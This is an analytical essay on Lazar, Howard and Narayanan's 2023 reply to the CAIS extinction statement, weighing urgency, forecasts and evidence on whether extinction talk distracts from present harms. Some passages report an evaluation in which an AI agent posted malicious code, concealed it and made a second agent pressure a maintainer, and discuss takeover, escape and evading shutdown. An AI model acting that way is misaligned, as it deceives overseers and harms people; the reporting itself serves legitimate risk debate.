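# Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's Essay "Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?"

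## The statement, the reply and the argument in outline

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* is an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They published it on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released a one-sentence statement about extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. The broader term "existential risk" also covers other disasters from which humanity could not recover. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan accept that AI might one day pose such a danger, but they argue that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent, and that the greatest dangers of a technology come from the people who control it.

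### The CAIS statement and its signatories

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, or CAIS statement, endorsed a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement contains no policy, no date and no account of how extinction would come about. The idea of a single sentence came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge. Roose (2023) reported the reason for its brevity in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the paper that the Center hoped to unite experts who shared a general worry about powerful AI but disagreed about the particular risks and remedies, and that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message.

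In a short preamble above the statement, the Center acknowledged that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". It singled out the most severe ones because people found it hard to voice concern about them, and because it wanted to make widely known how many experts took them seriously. The word "urgent" therefore appears in the preamble, where it describes AI's risks in general, but not in the statement. Hendrycks went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and said governments and industry should grapple with these while also confronting the threat from future systems.

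More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed; they had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Their co-winner, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed, nor had any of Meta's other leaders. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and people from outside the field, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. According to Roose, the text went first to a few prominent scientists, including Hinton, and then reached the companies, where some employees signed it.

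The statement came at the end of spring 2023. In March, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, and more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 16 May, Altman told a US Senate hearing that government intervention "will be critical", as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. He also asked the senators to consider licensing, which would require developers to get official permission to build or release a powerful AI model.

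### The three authors

Lazar became known for his work on the ethics of war. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a book on the protection of civilians, *Sparing Civilians* (2016), and many papers on what people may do when they are unsure of the consequences, including when they may impose a risk of death on others. In his later work on the political philosophy of AI, he asks who gains power when companies and governments act through automated systems, and what would make that power legitimate.

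Howard has built AI and taught others to build it. He created ULMFiT, an early method for training a language model on general text and then adapting it to a particular task. Later chatbots followed the same pattern. He and the mathematician Rachel Thomas founded fast.ai, which offers a free course and a software library in deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that underlies current AI. Its stated purpose is to get people with unlikely backgrounds into the field.

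Narayanan led a Princeton project that uncovered how companies collect and use personal information on the web, and his research was among the first to show that machine-learning systems pick up cultural stereotypes. He and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist, wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil and a book of the same title. They describe AI Snake Oil as a project of "calling out dubious and harmful AI applications deployed here and now".

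The essay appeared in identical form on the fast.ai website and in AI Snake Oil, whose two writers renamed it AI as Normal Technology in September 2025 (it is now at normaltech.ai). The essay is only about eight hundred words long, and most of its claims come without evidence or elaboration.

### The argument in six steps

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan open by saying that 2023 was the year extinction risk from AI "went mainstream", with mentions from 10 Downing Street and in a White House strategy document. They say a powerful group of technologists still thinks the world is not taking the risk seriously enough, and they argue against that group.

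1. A global priority must be both important and urgent. The authors lay this down as what the phrase ought to mean: global priorities should be the most important and most urgent problems that humanity faces. Everything they go on to say about timing depends on the second half of that standard.

2. The phrase "risk from AI" suggests a rogue AI, but rogue humans will do harm sooner. A rogue AI is a system that acts on its own against human interests and escapes human control. The authors call the statement's wording ambiguous and say that it implies an agent of this kind. They then ask about people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. Whatever a rogue AI might be able to do, they argue, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do at a much earlier stage. They put the phrase in quotation marks and do not define it, though the list before it covers carelessness as well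 as malice.

3. A focus on rogue AI may strengthen the people who already control the technology. The authors appeal here to the history of technology, in which, they say, the greatest risks have come from people who use a technology to accumulate power and wealth. The industry leaders who signed the CAIS statement are the people best placed to do that with AI, and the regulations they have proposed against future rogue systems would "further cement their power". These words carry a link, and a reader's comment on AI Snake Oil identifies its target as an article about Altman's call for a government agency to license AI companies. The authors end with an image from Greek myth: the public should be wary of Prometheans who want to profit from bringing fire and also to be "trusted as the firefighters".

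4. Most signatories, the authors believe, think runaway AI is some way off. They reach this by asking why the statement singles out extinction when AI poses other grave risks to society. The world in May 2023 was still in a pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change, which the CAIS statement leaves out, had very likely begun. Is extinction from AI as pressing as these? If the signatories think that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, then the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make these systems safe and demand their elimination. The authors suppose instead that most signatories expect runaway AI to require a significant scientific advance that nobody can yet foresee.

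5. If so, urgent risks deserve more weight, and the public should decide what future it wants. Existing systems, the authors write, already cause "much more concentrated harm". They expect AI to worsen inequality and, in the hands of power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies, to undermine freedom. Work on these problems can begin without waiting for any breakthrough, and a society that neglects them gives little reason for confidence that it could handle harder ones later. The second consequence is about public debate. The authors want less alarm over ambiguous projections and more discussion of what to do, on the ground that the future of AI lies within humanity's collective control, perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. For them this means more than consulting people on the rules for a "god-like" AI: it means asking whether a democratic majority anywhere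 wants such systems at all.

6. Institutions should reduce existing risks and prepare for new ones. The authors want institutions that do both, learning about new risks as these come into view. They also want to empower groups who are underrepresented among the signatories, many of whom had warned for years about AI's effects on society and received less attention. The objects of study they recommend are ones that people can examine and control now: the design and use of existing systems, their immediate successors, and the social and political systems around them.

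The essay makes two independent arguments, one about timing and one about power. The argument about timing presents the signatories with a dilemma. Either they believe that extinction is close, and their conduct does not fit their belief, or they believe that it is distant, and it is not urgent, so other risks should come first. This argument rests on what the signatories think, and Lazar, Howard and Narayanan give no estimate of their own of when AI could become that dangerous. The argument about power concerns who would gain from rules written with rogue AI in mind, and it would apply even if the danger were near.

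Lazar, Howard and Narayanan do not define "urgent", but their examples suggest two meanings. A problem can be urgent because the harm has begun or could begin at any moment, as with the pandemic and the nuclear threat. It can also be urgent because effort now would do some good, and they stress that people can act on AI's present harms immediately. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do or plainly contribute to, such as bias, surveillance, fraud and misinformation, though the essay does not list them this way. The authors move quickly from existing harm to the inequality and lost freedom they predict, and they treat both as risks that people can reduce now.

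### Concessions and omissions

Lazar and colleagues concede much to their opponents. They grant that the advances of 2023 bring new risks, "including perhaps increasing the probability" that a future system goes rogue and wipes out humanity, and that extinction would be a terrible outcome. They claim that other AI risks are only "as important" as extinction, though clearly more urgent. They accept that possible extreme risks belong in the public conversation so long as they do not dominate it. They also say that building good institutions "definitely means applying the precautionary principle", the rule that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against a serious threat, and they want concrete steps to anticipate dangers that have not yet appeared. MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, a summary from Lazar's own research group, even argues that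 the best way to avoid existential risk is to build strong research communities that work on better-understood risks from actual AI systems.

The disagreement is over how much priority extinction risk should have. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan never call the risk impossible or negligible, and they give no probability for it. A direct reply on the AI Alignment Forum also frames the disagreement as one about priority in its title, *Yes, avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority*.

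The essay is also milder than some of the criticism that surrounded it. Many critics of the CAIS statement made the distraction claim, which holds that attention to extinction risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. The linguist Emily Bender made it bluntly in a tweet on the day the statement was released, comparing the signatories' warning to a shout of "Look a monster!" meant to draw attention away from the industry's own practices (quoted in Goudarzi 2023, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Lazar, Howard and Narayanan never use the word "distraction" and don't accuse anyone of deliberately diverting attention. They come closest to the claim when they ask that extreme risks not dominate the conversation and when they note how little attention earlier critics of AI received.

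Lazar, Howard and Narayanan explicitly worry about concentration of power, in which a few companies or governments gain control over AI and the wealth and influence it brings, but the only remedies they propose are better institutions and a wider range of voices. They do not set out an alternative to licensing or mention open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. By contrast, Altman told senators in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that OpenAI shared the weights of its strongest systems only with its partner Microsoft. A reader who knows the authors' other work, especially Howard's, may expect a defence of open models here, but the three made that case elsewhere.

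## Whether extinction from AI is an urgent problem

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan dispute the urgency of extinction risk more than its importance. A disaster is imminent if it could come soon. Work on it is urgent if starting late would make the outcome worse, which depends on both when the disaster could come and how long preparation takes. If a danger will arrive in twenty years, people can safely wait a long time to start on defences that take two years to build, but they should have started five years ago on defences that take twenty-five. Climate change, one of the essay's examples, was urgent in this sense decades before its worst effects, because greenhouse gases accumulate and power stations run for decades.

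To rank extinction risk below other AI risks on grounds of urgency, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan need to show that delaying work on it would do little harm. Most of their case is about how near each threat is: the pandemic is here, nuclear war is an imminent threat, and runaway AI is "a way off yet". One of their arguments does connect how near a threat is to whether work on it can wait. If runaway AI depends on an advance that nobody can foresee, then nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like, and safety work done now may be wasted, whereas work on surveillance or bias helps immediately. This is a fair argument about an unforeseeable technology, but it gets weaker the more the dangerous systems resemble existing ones, because researchers can then study the problem on models they already have.

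Not knowing when the danger will arrive is another reason to start preparing early. If there is a 20% chance that it arrives within five years, and preparation takes ten, anyone who waits for a clear sign accepts a 20% chance of being unprepared.

### How much a small chance of extinction should count

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan also claim that other AI risks are "as important" as extinction. The technologist Soroush Pour rejects this in his Alignment Forum reply, *Yes, avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority*. He argues that societies can recover from inequality or concentrated power, but not from extinction. He is surely right about inequality. His argument is weaker for concentrated power, because a society might not recover from a government that used AI to make its rule permanent.

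The philosopher Huw Price makes a more general argument in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title is his slogan for a basic rule of risk management: the worse a potential failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms send many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Price argues that, in the same way, people who want to set extinction risk aside carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to take it seriously. He was criticizing a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and he does not discuss Lazar, Howard and Narayanan.

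The rule has force because even a small chance of extinction puts many lives at risk. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. To suggest what risk might be tolerable, Price cites commercial aviation, which he reckons has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The same chance of extinction would still mean 800 expected deaths, counting only people now alive.

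The 1% in this calculation is an assumption, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone can estimate the real figure. An insurer can price car accidents because millions have happened, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. They argue that AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so the published probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Price replies that risk managers always work with rough and disputed numbers. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed for the inquiry put the risk nearer 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch even though nobody could have settled the disagreement with statistics.

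The calculation also leaves out tractability. Priorities depend on how much of the risk a given effort would remove, but the 80 million figure measures the whole risk. A programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.99% would prevent 800,000 expected deaths. The calculation ignores timing as well. It gives the same result for a 1% risk this year and a 1% risk spread over the rest of the century, although they call for very different schedules.

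Another objection is known to philosophers as Pascal's mugging. If a tiny probability of a vast loss always outweighs other concerns, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts this worry in general but thinks it irrelevant here, because the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That answer relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. It is still a reasonable answer to someone who would ignore the risk, but Lazar, Howard and Narayanan want extreme risks to stay in the conversation. Price's rule sets out when a danger deserves serious attention, which is a lower standard than the one for a global priority, the question they were arguing about.

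### What the signatories believed

The argument about timing rests on a guess that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. One signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, confirmed part of this two days after the essay appeared. He quoted the passage in his blog post *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* and wrote that he agreed with it, and with the conclusion that more urgent AI risks deserve more weight.

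Schneier signed the CAIS statement even though he did not think that AI posed any risk of human extinction. He had read it as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and said that he should learn not to sign group statements. His case supports Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's suspicion that signing did not mean believing in a near catastrophe. But he is only one of several hundred signatories, and he saw no extinction risk, whereas they thought most signatories saw a real but distant one.

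Pour cites other signatories' predictions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis expected it within a decade, Geoffrey Hinton within twenty years, and Sam Altman in the first half of the century. They were predicting when AGI would arrive, not when it would cause a disaster. Their predictions fit "a way off yet" well enough, but fit much less well with an advance that nobody can anticipate, since people don't usually predict a date for something they can't foresee. Pour adds that urgency also depends on how hard the problem is, and he calls this one "wickedly hard". If solving it would take a decade or two, the work was already urgent in 2023, even with AGI ten or twenty years away.

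### What forecasters expect in late 2026

Brookings' later *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) also argued that other harms should come first. It cited evidence that AI's improvement had recently slowed, but that evidence was out of date by the end of 2026.

The largest recent change came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. From this they calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that speedup by November 2026 was below 4%. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably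 arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. They also put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%.

These forecasts rely heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The group's dates have also moved a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. There is good reason to distrust the exact dates, but even a modest chance that they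 are right makes preparation urgent, and Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, gave a similar warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. He said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*), and he put the risk next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He used "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and in which a person could no more stop them than stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). This is not the same as extinction, but he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process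 or soon after, and he called it a terrible situation even if they did not. Hinton, who had signed the CAIS statement, said at the same event that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, was closer than he had ever believed.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more fully that AI will bring change slowly. They compare it to electricity, whose productivity gains took decades to appear because factories had to be redesigned around it. New AI methods may come quickly, but they think turning these into products and getting organisations to change how they work is slow, especially where errors are dangerous. They say this holds even if progress in methods speeds up without limit, so an automated researcher arriving in 2027 would not by itself prove them wrong.

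Lazar, Howard and Narayanan call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its users' intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. They are optimistic because an AI system has to earn trust. For example, a robot that stole paperclips after being told to fetch them quickly would be shut down long before anyone gave it power over anything important. An AI might also behave well in tests and badly later, but they consider this an engineering problem that AI can help to detect.

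Much therefore depends on whether an AI could do catastrophic harm before organisations adopt it widely. Christiano thinks it could. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might be beyond human control, and he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year (summarised in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that human attackers can do damage without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. It is hard to see why a rogue AI would have to wait either. Their argument about misuse, in this essay as in the 2025 one, depends on defenders keeping up, not on slow adoption.

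That second essay is about misuse and the powers of the state, and it gives no timetable for AI. It argues that measures that restrict activity before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what malicious users do, or bypass normal lawmaking might be justified, but need a stronger case. The 2023 essay, by contrast, endorsed the precautionary principle outright. The second essay instead recommends resilience, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and help for hospitals and power grids to find their own security flaws. Although it views AI as a normal technology, it treats this work as urgent because restricting the best models would give at most a few months before others caught up.

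### Should companies that fear extinction shut down?

In the sharpest passage of their essay, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan demand that executives who think the danger of extinction is near shut down their data centres at once. They imply that executives who refuse can't really believe the danger is near.

Pour answers that no company can solve the problem by stopping alone. If a careful company shuts down, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world is in more danger. He compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He proposes an agreement among governments and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

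This explains why a frightened executive might keep the data centres running. It doesn't explain why the same executive wouldn't publicly ask for every company to be stopped at the same time, which wouldn't weaken anyone's competitive position. The belief is also very convenient, since every company can think its rivals are the reckless ones. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that no lab joined when the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, asked all labs to pause in 2023. Companies trapped in a race would be expected to refuse, but so would companies that didn't believe the danger was close.

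Lazar, Howard and Narayanan also leave out a middle position. Someone can think that today's models are safe to run, that models ten years from now may not be, and that the safety work will take most of those ten years. Because the work would have to start soon, that person has good reason to call the problem urgent even though they have no reason to shut anything down today.

By late 2026 some people had come much closer to the belief that Lazar, Howard and Narayanan described, and they drew nearly the conclusion the essay said they should. Christiano said of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." The reasons he gave Patel were partly about security. He said the labs should pause until they can protect their research and models from theft, because if China stole a superintelligence in the making, they would lose the ability to slow down. Lifland and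 colleagues want a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement. Both proposals would have companies stop, though neither is the unilateral shutdown that the 2023 essay demanded.

OpenAI has also briefly paused training on its own. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward), Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now trains such models without live internet access. The pauses show that a leading company can stop by itself for a week or two when something specific goes wrong, but they are little evidence for or against Pour's argument, which concerns stopping for good.

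Public Citizen and other non-profits have since turned the dilemma into a legal claim. On 12 November 2026 they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. If the suit succeeded, it would remove part of Pour's objection, because none of the five developers would have to stop while the other four carried on, though it would not bind developers in China.

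### Collective control and the democratic majority

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's final reason for calm is their claim that people can collectively control the future of AI. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related idea, which they call the checkpoints argument. They reconstruct it from popular writing and don't attribute it to Lazar, Howard and Narayanan. The argument is that before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it run without depending on them for chips and electricity, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. Steven Pinker's version, the shortest, is "don't build one," but people could intervene at any of these points.

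Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists would work. By definition it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money on financial markets, break into computer systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This assumes a very capable system, but such behaviour is no longer purely hypothetical. Field reports Christiano's account of a safety evaluation in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, hid what it had done, and created a second agent to pose as a user and pressure the person who maintained the project.

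Lazar, Howard and Narayanan see more promise in the decision whether to build runaway AI at all, the earliest checkpoint. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, since new abilities have appeared in models without warning and the labs ignored the 2023 call for a pause. Recognising the danger is a particular difficulty for Lazar, Howard and Narayanan because they stress that the breakthrough is unforeseeable. If nobody can anticipate it, nobody can be confident of recognising the moment to refuse it, which weakens their claim that people can control whether such systems are built. And if people have the most control before such systems exist, that is a reason to use it early.

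They do say who should use it by asking whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems. Lazar returned to the theme later in 2023 in the *Science* editorial "AI safety on whose terms?", written with the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. They argued that technical experts should not decide alone which risks count and whose values a safe system should serve.

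In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against a race to build superintelligence, asked 2,000 American adults a question close to the essay's. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The poll covers one country and its sponsor is not neutral, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the wording alone. It suggests that companies are building towards such systems on terms that very few Americans would choose. However, the 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe and people who would never accept it, so the figure does not establish whether a majority would refuse such systems altogether.

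## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan imply that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but they never say so outright or offer evidence for it. They say only that extreme risks "should not dominate" public debate, and that many earlier critics of AI raised the alarm "without receiving so much attention". Someone can rank present harms above extinction without thinking that talk of extinction makes present harms worse, but there is little reason to stop one subject dominating debate unless the others lose by it.

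The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about bias or fraud, that newspapers and the public discuss present harms less, or that money, expertise and regulation go to extinction risk instead. Each version needs its own evidence. For example, voters might care as much as ever about biased hiring software while the regulator that should inspect it recruits specialists in biological weapons.

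### Finite attention

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, complained in 2023 that both sides asserted their views on distraction without evidence. He made a partial exception for *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, which at least explained how distraction might happen. The essay points out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that funders have to choose. Attention is limited too, and it tends to collect on one subject because people take cues from one another about what to attend to. Regulators focused on a rogue superintelligence may then have less time for other problems and write rules that suit those problems badly. For example, researchers who had to fill in questionnaires about how their work might add to existential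 risk might spend less time asking whether their models amplify social biases.

Richards and colleagues argue that putting extinction first may impair work on known harms, but not the other way round, because solving today's problems also helps to prevent later ones. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If attention is finite, present harms can also draw it away from extinction risk. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 piece whose author runs a think tank that advocates on extinction risk, makes this complaint, describing policymakers as "still worried about the wrong risks".

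The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) held that many AI risks have to be addressed together. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, a week after the statement, it listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization alongside extinction and argued that different risks often have the same remedy. It endorsed a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, to make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause. Such a rule could cover anything from copyright infringement to help with chemical weapons. Liability is a good example, but not every remedy is shared. As Swoboda and colleagues concede, cleaning bias and abuse out of training data might not reduce the risk of extinction, on some accounts of how extinction would happen.

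In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, the blogger Scott Alexander frames the disagreement as whether two topics are substitutes, so that interest in one reduces interest in the other, or complements, so that it increases it. He also points out that people rarely complain about one concern distracting from another outside the AI debate. Hardly anyone campaigns on climate change by attacking an interest in sport and fashion, for example. Whether AI's risks are substitutes or complements is a factual question, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on it.

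### What individuals worry about

The best evidence concerns individual opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi report three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

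They divided participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

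The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines, in points on each scale, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
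| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously and, if anything, also made AI seem more capable of present harms. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

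The exception is the −0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms lower. The result only just missed significance after correction (adjusted P = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The distraction claim predicts such a drop, which is why the third experiment matters. There the effect was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from the published P value gives a range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely. The impact question also seems to have been a crude measure. Participants rated the impact of existential and present harms about equally, which is odd if they understood existential harms to include human extinction.

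Participants saw only five headlines, far fewer than people see over months of news. The experiments also added catastrophe stories to what participants already knew, whereas on a real front page an extinction story takes the place of another story, which is what worries the critics. And because participants rated each risk separately, they could express more concern about one without expressing less about another.

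Longer exposure can change people's views much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. People who attend such a talk are not typical, but a null result for headlines may not apply to people who have heard the whole argument.

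Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, responded on social media to Hoes and Gilardi's paper and admitted that he "was wrong about the distraction argument". He said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individual opinion from the coalitions that try to influence policy, and thought the distraction claim had failed for the coalitions too. In his view, people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

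### What the media and the public discuss

Counts of news articles suggest that extinction has not dominated coverage of AI's risks. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms or risks from AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks featured in 7.24% of them, societal risks such as job losses and election misinformation in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and invasions of privacy in 32.9%. When the researchers checked the model against 1,060 summaries they had labelled by hand, it had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Such errors are unlikely to explain why societal risks featured seven times as often as existential ones. A more serious limitation is that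 the figures pool almost three years of news, so they can't show whether present harms received a smaller share of coverage once extinction became a story.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, found 74 opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Short-term risks were central to 31 of them and long-term or existential risks to 11, while the rest made no core argument about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after the release of ChatGPT, but pieces on short-term risks increased much faster. The sample is tiny, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term or existential risks. Still, the team had no obvious wish to defend people who talk about extinction, since one member had co-written a piece in February 2023 whose headline translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems".

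Present harms could gain space alongside extinction because coverage of AI was growing so fast. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the increase gave almost any related topic more room than before, even as the tone became more cautious and sometimes alarmist. The extra room may have come from subjects outside AI. Richards and colleagues also worried about this, naming climate change, pandemics and migration.

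Grunewald used Google search data from the start of 2022 onward to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches on other topics, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

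The copyright result fits the distraction claim, and Grunewald's estimate for searches about "AI ethics" is also slightly negative (−0.1, with a margin of error that excludes zero). Yet in both cases the actual number of searches rose after extinction became news in the spring of 2023. His method can't settle the matter, because it assumes that the other influences on each topic are unrelated to one another. That assumption would fail if, for example, the release of a new chatbot prompted both a lawsuit by novelists and a round of warnings about extinction. Grunewald himself called the model inaccurate and the evidence weak.

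He also found that prominent critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the burst of extinction coverage as before it. Some gained many followers at once around that time, including Narayanan and Emily Bender, who had compared the CAIS statement to a shout about a monster.

More recent surveys suggest that extinction has trouble holding the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written for campaigners, cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. The share concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking more about existential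 risk. Such an unpersuasive message seems unlikely to drive other worries out of public debate. Officials and funders are a different audience, however, and it takes far fewer people to persuade them.

### Where money, expertise and regulation go

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their legislation on future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

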